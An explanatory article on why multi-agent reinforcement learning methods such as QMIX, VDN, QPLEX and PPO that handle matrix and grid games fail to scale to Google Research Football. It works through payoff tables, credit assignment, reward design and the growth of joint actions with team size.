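# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning that works on matrix and grid games struggles in simulated football

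## The question, the basic ideas and the football simulator

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers usually develop its methods on small games, such as a payoff table with a few cells or a grid with two players. Full-size football is much harder, with many players, long matches and few goals, and methods that do well on small games often do badly on it.

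Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, trained seven methods in one football simulator, on tasks ranging from short drills to full matches. QMIX, a widely used method, won 86.9% of the time in a drill where three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper, but 0.0% of the time in five-a-side matches. Other methods in the study won nearly all of their five-a-side matches and roughly half of their eleven-a-side ones, so learning the full game is possible.

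"Fails to scale" can therefore mean several things. A method may learn nothing, as QMIX did in the matches. It may learn to beat only the scripted opponent it trained against. Song and colleagues found that their successful teams all came to play similarly, with one player dribbling through the weak points of the scripted defence while teammates drew defenders away. Or a method may play well but need hardware and training time that most research groups lack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that TiZero, the first system to master the eleven-a-side game from scratch, trained for 45 days on a large amount of hardware. An explanation of one of these outcomes may not apply to the others.

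### How several agents learn

The usual formal model is the Markov game. It consists of N agents, a set of states S, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule P, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step all agents act at once, and their choices together form the joint action. The rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) gives the probability of each next state, and each agent receives its reward.

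Suppose a winger and a striker can each run, pass or shoot, and the state records where they stand and who has the ball. If the winger passes while the striker runs, the striker probably ends up on the ball near goal. If the striker instead stops to attempt a pass of his own, the ball probably runs loose. Multi-agent reinforcement learning differs from the single-agent kind because the result of an agent's action also depends on what other agents choose to do. This is a bigger problem during learning, because the striker's behaviour keeps changing while the winger is trying to learn the value of a pass.

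Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. For whole matches, Song and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so a goal 200 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate goal. Teammates who share one reward function play a cooperative game, while the two teams play a zero-sum game.

**Value-based and policy-gradient learning.** A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. Value-based methods get one indirectly: they estimate how good each action is, written Q(s, a), and pick the best. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, give the standard update, in which α is the learning rate and r the reward just received:

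Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

For example, a single learner might control whichever attacker has the ball and estimate the value of shooting from a certain spot at 0.20, with α at 0.1. If it shoots and scores, r is 1, the attack ends, and the estimate rises to 0.28. The pass that brought the ball to that spot earned no reward, and its estimate is still zero. The next time the learner updates the pass's estimate, the pass leads to a position now worth 0.28, so with γ at 0.99 the estimate rises to about 0.028. In this basic form, value spreads backwards from goals one step at a time and shrinks with each step. That is fast enough when an attack lasts a few seconds.

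Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. If a policy shoots half the time and passes half the time, and shooting brings 0.3 goals on average and passing 0.1, the overall average is 0.2. An action's difference from this average is called its advantage. Shooting does 0.1 better than average and passing 0.1 worse, so the update makes shooting more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. With the limit of 0.2 that Song and colleagues used, the learner gains nothing more by raising the probability of shooting from 0.5 to beyond 0.6.

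In **centralised training with decentralised execution**, agents train in a simulator with access to the whole pitch and to each other's actions and networks. After training, each agent has to act on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes two main families of these methods. In one, a "critic" network uses all the information to estimate how good each situation is, and each agent's policy learns from those estimates. The agents don't use the critic when they play.

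The other family is value factorisation, which builds the team's value out of one value per agent. The simplest method, VDN (value decomposition networks), adds them up. If the winger's values are 0.1 for running, 0.4 for passing and 0.2 for shooting, and the striker's are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the best total is 0.9, when the winger passes and the striker runs. Each player can find its part of that choice from its own three values. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's, so the individually best choices still make up the team's best choice. However, QMIX cannot represent some team values, and Amato notes that it should fail where an agent's best choice depends on what a teammate does at the same instant. This is a problem in football because the game relies on passing.

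The **credit assignment** problem is working out which players earned a reward, and when. When a team scores, every player on it gets the same +1, including the winger who beat a defender thirty steps earlier and the full-back who stood still.

Value factorisation implicitly assigns credit to each agent. *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that VDN's update for one agent equals the update of an agent learning alone, plus an extra reward equal to the change in the teammates' estimated values. If the winger's pass raises the striker's estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, the winger receives an extra reward of about 0.3. This is sensible as long as the striker's estimates are informative, but they tell us very little before the team has seen any goals. According to the same paper, credit can be misassigned when team rewards are sparse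 (rare). The paper adds a further reward for acting consistently with teammates, which improved both VDN and QMIX on two drills with two attackers each.

**Parameter sharing** means using one network for all ten players on a team instead of training a separate network for each. Every step of play then provides ten players' worth of experience for training the same weights. However, a centre-back and a striker that receive similar inputs will behave alike, so Song and colleagues add a player identifier to the input.

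**Self-play and non-transitivity.** In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. A penalty taker who always shoots left soon meets a copy that has learned to dive left, and has to start varying its shots. This is meant to keep the opponent improving at the same pace as the learner. But beating the latest opponent does not necessarily mean getting better overall, because strength can be non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock loses to paper.

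Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, trained an agent A against the simulator's scripted opponent until it won by 4.25 goals on average. They then froze A and trained a second agent, B, against it. B beat A by 11.93 goals but lost to the scripted opponent by 0.27. That loss is within one standard deviation of a draw, so the results don't quite establish a cycle in which each player beats the next, but if strength were a single scale, B should have beaten the scripted opponent heavily. B is close to a best response to A, which is the game theory term for the policy that does best against a given opponent. The margin by which such an opponent can beat A is a measure of A's exploitability.

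### Google Research Football

Most of the large-scale evidence comes from the simulator in that experiment, which Google released as open-source software in June 2019. Kurach and colleagues built it on an existing game called GameplayFootball. The simulator has eleven players a side, with offside, corners, penalties, handballs and yellow and red cards. Players tire and differ in speed and accuracy, but both teams get the same squad. A full match lasts 3,000 steps at ten steps per second, so five minutes of play represent ninety. Kurach and colleagues measured about 140 million steps a day on one six-core machine, or about 47,000 matches.

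By default, the learner controls one "active" player, who must be the player on the ball when the team has possession. Simple rules move the other ten. For example, they run towards the ball when the team has lost it and go forward with the active player in attack. The opposing team is a scripted bot, usually called the built-in AI. Its difficulty setting runs from 0 to 1 (0.05 for easy, 0.6 for medium, 0.95 for hard) and changes how fast it reacts and decides. The bot never adapts, so it is in effect part of the environment, as Kurach and Bachem (2019) pointed out at the release in *Introducing Google Research Football*.

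Researchers can also control several players at once, in which case the simulator takes a list of actions, one per player. In this setting, Song and colleagues leave the goalkeeper to the built-in AI because goalkeepers have a different set of actions, so five-a-side has four learning agents and eleven-a-side has ten. A result on "the full game" can therefore refer to two very different problems, one with a single learned player and ten scripted teammates, the other with ten learned players.

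**What an agent observes.** The simulator offers screen pixels, a coarse map of the pitch, or a list of 115 numbers. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, breaks the list down:

| Content | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Positions of all 22 players (x and y) | 44 |
| Directions of movement of all 22 players | 44 |
| Ball position (x, y and height) | 3 |
| Ball direction | 3 |
| Who has the ball: nobody, left team or right team | 3 |
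| Which player is active | 11 |
| Type of play, such as normal, corner or penalty | 7 |

Every agent therefore observes the whole pitch, and teammates' inputs differ mainly in which player they mark as active. This means that hidden information, a popular explanation for the difficulty, is not the main problem, at least in this simulator. The score and the time remaining are in the simulator's raw data but not among the 115 numbers, so a policy given only those numbers cannot adjust its play when its team is a goal down with ten seconds left.

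The choice of input also affects results. In an early test with one controlled player against the easy opponent, Kurach and colleagues' agent won by an average of 5.73 goals after 500 million steps with the 115 numbers as input, and by 12.89 with several consecutive pitch maps stacked together. Some small tests also shrink the input, such as the drills in *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which have states of 26 to 34 numbers. *SLICR* (2026) keeps all 115 for drills with a single attacker.

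An agent chooses from 19 actions, numbered 0 to 18 in EnvPool's *Google Research Football* documentation. Eight are directions of movement, and four are kicks: short pass, long pass, high pass and shot. The rest are sprinting, sliding, dribbling, standing idle, and three separate commands to stop moving, sprinting or dribbling. Movement and sprinting are "sticky", which means they continue until the agent stops them. The conference version of *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) lists a twentieth action, which sends the goalkeeper rushing out, but the later revision drops it.

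The designers also tried an action for switching the active player in defence, but removed it because policies used it to hand control back to the scripted players. Some other action sets still contain a "built-in" action that does this explicitly. Song and colleagues advise against these sets because a team that uses the action is partly controlled by the scripted bot.

**Randomness.** In the default mode, the same shot from the edge of the penalty area can go in one time and miss the next. The built-in AI's actions also vary at random. An optional deterministic mode removes this randomness, so a fixed policy against a fixed opponent replays the same match every time. In the default mode, a single goal is weak evidence about the action that produced it. It takes a few hundred attempts at each shot to distinguish one that scores three times in ten from one that scores twice in ten.

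**Rewards.** The scoring reward is +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. An untrained team may play for a very long time without scoring, because a goal requires an unbroken series of good actions to get past the defence and the keeper. Kurach and colleagues therefore added the checkpoint reward. They divide the opponent's half into ten regions by distance from goal, and the team earns +0.1 the first time it has the ball in each region. A team that scores from further out also receives any checkpoint rewards it hasn't yet earned, so it loses nothing by shooting early. Checkpoint rewards total at most +1 per episode (one complete drill or match).

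An attack in a short drill can therefore earn at most 2.0, as *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for its own version. Each checkpoint is rewarded only once per episode. A drill is a single attack, so the checkpoints guide all of it, but in a 3,000-step match the first goal or the first few good attacks use them up, and after that only goals affect the reward. The "dense" reward, as researchers call scoring plus checkpoints, is therefore fairly sparse for most of a match. Neither the scoring reward nor the dense reward gives credit for a tackle or for keeping a defensive line, except when these prevent the opponent from scoring.

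### Counting joint actions

An obvious possible reason that performance collapses between drills and full matches is the growth in the number of joint actions. With n agents and k actions each, there are kⁿ joint actions, so each added player multiplies the number by k.

| Setting | Joint actions | Values needed if each agent rates only its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, three actions | 9 | 6 |
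| Three footballers, 19 actions | 6,859 | 57 |
| Four footballers (five-a-side without the keeper) | 130,321 | 76 |
| Ten footballers (eleven-a-side without the keeper) | about 6.1 trillion | 190 |

For a full match, the number of joint actions in the middle column looks too large to explore. Song and colleagues trained for ten million steps on the three-attacker drill, enough to try each of the 6,859 combinations more than 1,400 times. They trained for a hundred million steps on the eleven-a-side match. Even if the team never repeated a joint action, that would cover only about one in 61,000, without accounting for the same joint action having different effects in different states of play. Ruling out pointless choices does not help much. Song and colleagues block passes, shots and dribbles while the opponent has the ball, which leaves at most 14 actions per player, but ten players still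 have about 289 billion combinations.

These numbers are prohibitive only for a learner that treats each joint action as a separate item, such as a single controller with one output for every combination. Agents with their own policies each pick from 19 actions, so ten agents need only 190 outputs in total. Value factorisation also avoids enumerating the combinations. Amato explains that finding the best joint action under VDN or QMIX takes work proportional to the number of agents, because each agent maximises over its own actions. QMIX was designed to avoid this explosion but still scored zero, while other methods in the same study won matches despite facing the same 6.1 trillion combinations.

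The number of joint actions could still do harm indirectly. A factorised value has to summarise the effects of trillions of combinations from a tiny sample of them, and Song and colleagues suggest that the size of the state and action spaces may be why the value-based methods lagged. Their results only partly fit this explanation. QMIX won 57.5% of the time in an easy counter-attack drill with ten controlled players and 6.1 trillion joint actions, but it never won in five-a-side, which has 130,321. Only four of the ten players take a real part in the counter-attack, while the others stand far from the ball, but four players with 19 actions each still have as many joint actions as in five-a-side.

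The two tests also differ in other ways. The counter-attack lasts at most 400 steps and ends as soon as the team scores or loses the ball, so the agents don't have to learn to defend. The match lasts 3,000 steps and continues through lost possession, conceded goals and kick-offs, while the reward becomes sparse after the first successes.

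## Matrix games and what they reveal about coordination

Agents can fail to coordinate even with only nine joint actions to choose from, so the size of football's action space cannot fully explain the failures there. Researchers isolate coordination failures with matrix games, in which two agents each pick an action at the same moment, a table gives their shared reward, and the game ends. Because these games have no clock, no opponent and only one situation to learn, researchers can work out by hand what a method will do.

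### A payoff table worked by hand

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, used this table, with agent 1's actions in the rows and agent 2's in the columns:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

In football, A could mean that the winger plays a through ball and the striker runs behind the defence. If both players choose A, the team has a clear chance to score. If only one does, the team loses the ball. B and C are safe choices, such as holding position, which gain and lose nothing as long as the teammate also plays safe.

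A single controller that picked both actions would try the nine combinations and keep the one that yields 8. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states more generally that planning for a cooperative team that observes everything is a single-agent problem, although this reduction does not apply to agents that decide separately.

Two agents that learn separately usually miss the payoff of 8, which requires both to choose A. Early in training the teammate acts at random, so A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 on average, while B and C each earn (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. Each agent therefore learns to rate A as its worst action and chooses it less often, which lowers A's average payoff for the other agent.

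If the teammate chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 8p − 12(1 − p) and B is worth −12p, so A is better only when p is above 3/8. A random teammate chooses A with probability 1/3, slightly below this threshold. If the penalty were −7 instead of −12, A would average −2 against a random teammate and B would average −2.33, and the same learners would probably find the best outcome.

This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it in games where an agent's action in a worse equilibrium gives a higher reward on average when the other player's action is arbitrary. An equilibrium is a joint action that neither agent can improve on by changing only its own action. Both agents choosing B is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to A alone changes the reward from 0 to −12.

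### The climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, had studied the same difficulty two decades earlier. Their climbing game has this table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

With a random teammate, C is the best action for both agents, so they both start with C and earn 5. While agent 1 keeps choosing C, agent 2 finds that B earns 6 and switches. Agent 1 then finds that B earns 7 and switches too. The agents stay there because, although both choosing A would earn 11, the payoff falls from 7 to −30 if only one of them switches to A.

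The penalty game has two best outcomes, worth 10 each, and a safe one worth 2. If the agents aim for different best outcomes, they receive a penalty k. Against a random teammate, an action that aims for a best outcome averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the safe action looks better once k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that the larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached a best outcome.

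Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observe each other's actions and learn a value for every joint action. These agents did little better. They had learned that a reward of 10 was available, but they weighted each joint action by how often the teammate had chosen its part of it, so a 10 looked unlikely if the teammate had always played safe. Claus and Boutilier then tried optimistic agents, which value each action as if the teammate will respond in the best way. Pure optimism did badly because there are two 10s and each agent could aim for a different one. When the agents also took into account the estimated chance that the teammate would match, they reached a 10 every time.

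Claus and Boutilier proved that learners like these almost surely settle on some equilibrium if they explore less and less over time, though not necessarily the best one. They also doubted the theorem's practical value in complicated games, because the less the agents explore, the longer each move to a better joint action takes.

Later researchers repeated these games with neural networks. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), agents play each game for 25 rounds, so the best possible total is 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that three comparison methods earned 150 to 175 in the climbing game, while an optimistic version of PPO, which gives less weight to bad results, earned 275. In the penalty game with a penalty of −25 or worse, the comparison methods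 earned 50, equal to the safe payoff of 2 in every round, and the optimistic version earned 250. With no penalty, every method earned 250.

### Why adding and mixing cannot fit the table

Value factorisation was meant to help agents coordinate by training their values together. But two such methods, VDN and QMIX, fail on Son and colleagues' payoff table, for slightly different reasons.

VDN assumes that Q(a₁, a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂). In any table built this way, the value of (A, A) plus the value of (B, B) equals the value of (A, B) plus the value of (B, A), because both sides add up the same four numbers. In the real table the left side is 8 and the right side is −24, so no choice of per-agent values fits. The closest additive table has about −6.2 where both agents choose A, −4.9 where one does and −3.6 where neither does. VDN learned these values in the experiment in *QPLEX* (2020), and so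 ranked the best joint action last.

QMIX is more flexible because separate networks generate the weights of its mixing network from the game state (*QMIX*, 2018), so the winger's value can count for more in one situation than in another. Because these weights cannot be negative, the mixing is monotonic, meaning ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

A monotonic mix still cannot represent the table. When agent 2 chooses A, agent 1 does better with A (8) than with B (−12), so the mix needs Q₁(A) > Q₁(B). When agent 2 chooses B, agent 1 does better with B (0) than with A (−12), so the mix also needs Q₁(B) > Q₁(A), which contradicts the first condition. Within a single state, QMIX can only represent games in which an agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same whatever its teammate does.

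In Son and colleagues' experiment, QMIX learned a value of about −8.08 for each of the five cells that involve A and about 0 for the other four. The actual payoffs in those five cells are one 8 and four −12s, which average −8, so the network had in effect averaged the good outcome with the failed attempts to reach it. Both agents then avoid A and earn 0.

A monotonic table with 8 for (A, A) and −6 everywhere else would fit better, with a total squared error of 288 instead of 320, and would lead both agents to choose A. Training did not find it, presumably because each agent ranks A last from the first updates. So the failure comes partly from what QMIX can represent and partly from how training proceeds.

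Son and colleagues also tested a game in which two or four predators chase prey on a grid. The team earns 1 if at least two predators catch a prey together and is penalized P if one catches it alone. With a small penalty, every method learned to hunt. With four predators and larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

### QTRAN, weighted QMIX and QPLEX

Factorisation lets agents act separately if it satisfies individual-global-max (IGM), which means that when each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the result is the team's best joint action. Adding the agents' values or mixing them monotonically guarantees IGM, but both methods are stricter than necessary. IGM is easy to satisfy for Son and colleagues' table, since each agent only needs to give A its highest value.

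QTRAN, proposed by Son and colleagues, trains one network to estimate the value of each joint action, with no restriction on the form of that estimate. It also learns per-agent values, which must sum to the joint value at the joint action the agents would pick, and to at least the joint value everywhere else. In the experiment, agent 1's values were 3.84, −2.06 and −2.25, and agent 2's were 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. For (A, A) the sum is 8.00, exactly the true value. For (A, B) it is 6.13, far above the true −12, but this does no harm because it is still below 8.

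The loose condition causes problems in larger games. A bad joint action can have a sum close to that of the best one (6.13 compared with 8.00, for example), and Son and colleagues found that this made training less stable. Their second version, QTRAN-alt, tightens the condition. With four predators and the largest penalty, the original version never reached a positive score, while QTRAN-alt's score kept rising over ten million steps. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that newer methods often outperform both versions. It also notes that the proofs show that QTRAN satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

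***Weighted QMIX*** (2020) traces QMIX's failure to weighting every joint action equally in the fit. The method keeps the monotonic mix but gives full weight to promising joint actions and a smaller weight α to the rest. With α at 0.1, the weighted average of the five cells that involve A rises from −8 to (8 − 4.8)/1.4, or about +2.3, and A becomes attractive. To identify the promising joint actions, the method has to learn a separate, unrestricted joint value, as QTRAN does.

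QPLEX uses advantages, which measure how much worse an action is than the best one. Each agent's best action has an advantage of 0, and its other actions have negative advantages. QPLEX multiplies these by positive weights that can depend on the whole joint action, then adds the results to the value of the best outcome. Suppose that value is 8, each agent's best action is A, and B has an advantage of −2 for each agent. If one agent chooses B, a weight of 10 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both do, weights of 2 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. The weights never change an advantage's sign, so each agent still prefers A while the totals match the payoff table.

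| Method | Both choose A | One chooses A | Neither chooses A | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 | |
| VDN | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 | 0 |
| QMIX | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| QTRAN (joint value) | 8 | −12 | 0 | 8 |
| QPLEX | 8 | −12 | 0 | 8 |

A method that can represent the best joint action may still fail to learn it. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study training that starts from a poor joint action. They call a joint action a stable point if training that currently favours it continues to favour it. QPLEX has several poor stable points, so training that starts at one can stay there. For weighted QMIX, they give a payoff table in which the best joint action is not stable at any value of the weighting parameter α. This seems to conflict with the proof in *Weighted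 QMIX* that its weighting recovers the best joint action.

Tao and colleagues propose learning in rounds. After each round, the method subtracts the reward of the joint action it settled on from every payoff and sets negative results to zero. Suppose the first round on Son and colleagues' table ends at a reward of 0. The −12s then become 0, while the 8 stays. In the second round, action A averages 2.67 against a random teammate and the other actions average 0, so the agents find the 8.

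How agents explore also matters. Son and colleagues had the agents act at random for 20,000 steps, to compare only what each method can represent. In practice, agents mostly choose the action that currently looks best. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed QMIX's monotonicity constraint and analysed both kinds of exploration. Under random exploration, the network can fit every payoff exactly and still rank individual agents' actions wrongly, with nothing to correct the error. The paper also proves that these wrong solutions are unstable under nearly greedy exploration, so small disturbances push training away from them. The unconstrained version found the best outcome in the paper's matrix games.

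The proof applies to networks that already fit every payoff, and doesn't cover how long agents take to encounter the important ones. If each agent explores 10% of the time and both currently prefer B, they try (A, A) about once in 900 plays. With football's 19 actions, they would try a specific pass together with a specific run about once in 36,000 steps.

### Two conventions that are equally good

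In Son and colleagues' table, the agents avoid the single best outcome because failed attempts at it are penalized. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with no penalty and two best outcomes. In this XOR game, each agent chooses 1 or 2, and the team earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Similarly, when two midfielders are near a loose ball, one should go for it and the other should cover, but it doesn't matter who does which.

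No method that relies on IGM can represent this table. If agent 1 values action 1 above action 2, then every best joint action includes action 1, so (2, 1) must have a value below 1 even though its reward is 1. If both agents value their actions equally, all four joint actions get the same value. This applies to QPLEX as well as VDN and QMIX, because the argument uses only the IGM property.

When Fu and colleagues trained the three methods on random data, none reached zero error. But when the agents explored in the usual nearly greedy way, all three methods learned that one of the two good outcomes was worth about 1, which is enough to play the game perfectly. Claus and Boutilier had seen the same in a game that gives a reward of 10 when two agents choose the same option. Independent learners settled quickly, half the time on one option and half on the other. Random differences early in training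 determine which good outcome the agents settle on.

Two agents that share a policy network and receive the same input choose action 1 with the same probability α, so their choices differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5. Fu and colleagues prove that policy-gradient learning can reach the full reward of 1 with separate policies. Telling the shared network which agent it is controlling also works, which is one reason for the player identifier in football.

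Fu and colleagues extended XOR over several steps in a grid game called Bridge, in which two agents have to cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one must wait for the other. Policy-gradient agents with separate networks or an identifier reached the best possible score, −0.48. A shared policy without an identifier scored −0.64, QMIX −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. The factorised methods, QMIX and QPLEX, had solved XOR with ordinary exploration but did not solve this longer version.

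Separate policies settle on one convention because each agent draws its action without knowing the other's. Fu and colleagues also tried policies that act in order, with each agent seeing the choices of those before it. In two-player XOR, which rewards the agents for choosing different actions, agent 1 can then pick either action at random and agent 2 picks the other. In a four-player version, where all four actions must differ, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. The sequential policy used all 24, while separate policies settled on one. However, sequential policies require agents to know their teammates' current actions during play, so execution is no longer decentralised.

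Fu and colleagues then tested larger games, starting with small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit. Policy-gradient methods beat a strong value-based method on nine of ten maps. On some maps, a shared network did much better when it was given an identifier for each agent. With five marines against six, it won 89.1% of battles with the identifier and 35.3% without it. Separate networks won 44.4% on that map and did badly on several maps with more units, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the number of parameters to train.

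**Football drills.** In Google Research Football they compared two PPO versions with CDS, a method that adds exploration rewards to QMIX or QPLEX. The numbers are median win rates in percent:

| Drill | PPO, shared network with identifier | PPO, separate networks | CDS with QMIX | CDS with QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 90.7 | 90.2 | 73.7 | 83.6 |
| Counter-attack, easy | 79.5 | 92.4 | 43.0 | 40.4 |
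| Counter-attack, hard | 68.2 | 67.8 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Corner | 27.3 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4 | 53.3 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 75.1 |

The best PPO version won more often than CDS in five of the six drills. In the pass-and-shoot drill, which has only two learning agents, both PPO versions won clearly less often than CDS. Fu and colleagues suspect that the distance-based checkpoint reward led PPO to learn a poor strategy there. The results fit their theory that factorisation struggles when there are many good ways to play, but the comparison does not isolate that cause, because CDS differs from PPO in its exploration rewards and training settings as well as in how it represents values.

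Sequential policies changed the style of play more than the results. In the three-against-one drill, they passed the ball through all three attackers before scoring, while the other policies tended to shoot from outside the penalty area. Sequential policies won 92.7% of the time, against about 90% for the others. With another policy-gradient method, sequential play did not visibly change behaviour in the hard counter-attack or the corner drill. Fu and colleagues also found that sequential policies learn more slowly, particularly with many agents.

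### More agents

Most of these games have two players. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), which introduced VDN, left larger teams to future work. Adding agents to a matrix game can make coordination much harder, even when each agent has few actions.

*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a version of the climbing game for n agents. The team earns n if everyone chooses the first of three actions, nothing if only some do, and n/2 if nobody does. If teammates choose at random, the first action has the same expected reward as each of the two safe actions when there are two agents. Each additional agent halves its relative value, so with ten agents it is worth 1/256 as much as a safe action. A learner that estimated a separate value for every joint action could not learn the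 table in the time allowed because there were too many entries. The factorised learners ranked the safe actions correctly.

The XOR game scales in a similar way. With ten players who must all choose different actions, about one random joint action in 2,756 succeeds. *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022) reports that MAPPO, which is PPO with a centralised critic, learned no valid strategy when trained with ten players from the start. Curricula that varied the number of players solved the game.

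*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) gives an exact relationship between team size and how often a policy-gradient sample is useful. In its example, N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team earns 1 only if everyone chooses 1.

After each play, an agent estimates how the reward would change if it chose 1 slightly more often. The estimate is the reward multiplied by the slope of the log-probability of the action it took. When each agent chooses 1 with probability one half, that slope is +2 for choosing 1 and −2 for choosing 0. The reward is zero unless every agent chose 1, so every agent's estimate is +2 with probability (1/2)ᴺ and otherwise zero, which leaves the policies unchanged. On average, the policies therefore change once in 4 plays with two agents, once in 16 with four and once in 1,024 with ten.

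In this game, the variance of the estimate falls as agents are added, as Lowe and colleagues note in their appendix, although people often describe the problem as one of growing variance. The average falls faster than the standard deviation, and the ratio of the two is 1/√(2ᴺ − 1), which is 0.58 for two agents and 0.03 for ten.

The proposition misstates the reward as 1 whenever all agents choose the same action, but the reward used in the proof is 1 only when they all choose 1. Under the stated reward, everyone choosing 0 is as good as everyone choosing 1. The true gradient is therefore zero when each agent chooses either action with probability one half, and there is no correct direction to move in.

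A better baseline helps only a little. Suppose an agent knows the payoffs and compares its reward with the average reward it would have received given its teammates' actions. It then learns something whenever all its teammates chose 1, even if it chose 0 itself. This doubles the chance of a useful sample, but that chance still halves with every agent added.

Lowe and colleagues' remedy, MADDPG, trains each agent with a critic that takes in every agent's actions. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the average distance from a landmark with three agents was 1.767, against 1.858 for the same kind of learner without this critic. With six agents, the distances were 3.345 and 3.350, so most of the advantage in distance disappeared, although MADDPG still had fewer collisions. Amato notes that few researchers still use MADDPG, though many later methods adopted its centralised critic.

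**How much noise teammates add.** Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, ask how much extra variance an agent's gradient has when its critic takes in everyone's actions, compared with a critic that knows only the agent's own action and averages over the rest. They prove that

extra variance ≤ (n − 1) (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where n is the number of agents, ε is the largest difference any one agent's choice can make to the expected reward, B is the largest slope of the agent's log-probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. The growth is at most linear. Going from four learning agents in five-a-side to ten in a full match triples the bound. Raising γ from 0.95, which Lowe and colleagues used, to the 0.995 that Song and colleagues used for matches makes it about ten times larger, so on this measure the length of the game can matter more than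 the size of the team.

Kuba and colleagues assume that the sets of states and actions are finite or bounded, that policies change smoothly with their parameters and take the full state as input, and that the critics are exact. Exact critics are the hardest of these assumptions to meet in football, where a critic has been trained on almost no goals early on. The result is an upper bound, so the variance may grow more slowly in a particular game.

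The bound no longer depends on n when the baseline comes from COMA, an earlier method that compares an agent's action with its average alternative. Kuba and colleagues also derived the baseline that minimizes variance. In one StarCraft battle, adding it to MAPPO cut the standard deviation of the gradient's size by two thirds.

The two results describe different difficulties. Kuba and colleagues bound how much noise teammates add, and a good baseline removes much of it. In Lowe and colleagues' game, agents almost never see the reward, and a baseline cannot make up for that. Football falls between these cases. It never requires ten players to make the same choice at once, and most goals depend on a few players near the ball.

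Large teams are not always a problem. Son and colleagues tested ten agents that each choose how much of a resource to use, from 0 to 9, with a reward for getting the total right. There are ten billion joint actions, but VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all found the best result with ordinary exploration. Many combinations give a good total, so the agents don't need to find one particular joint action.

### What the small games leave out

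In a matrix game, a wrong value estimate affects only one round. In a football match, the error also spreads to earlier positions. If QMIX estimates a position's value as 0 when a coordinated move there is worth 8, its estimates for every earlier position that leads there will be lower as well. Playing over time also makes coordination easier, though, because a football agent chooses an action ten times a second and sees where its teammates are moving. A winger can wait until the striker has started to run and then pass, whereas players in a matrix game must choose simultaneously.

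**Exploration.** In 20,000 random plays, Son and colleagues' agents tried each of the matrix's nine cells more than 2,000 times. In five-a-side football, the same number of steps could cover at most 15% of the joint actions once, in a single state of play. A team must also get the ball into a suitable position before it can try a through ball, whereas agents in a matrix game can try any joint action from the start of every play.

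Agents have nothing to observe in matrix games, so these games cannot show what happens under partial observation, when agents see different things. QTRAN has a third network to correct for hidden information, and in Son and colleagues' matrix experiment that network's correct output is zero. This limitation matters little for Google Research Football, where every agent sees the whole pitch.

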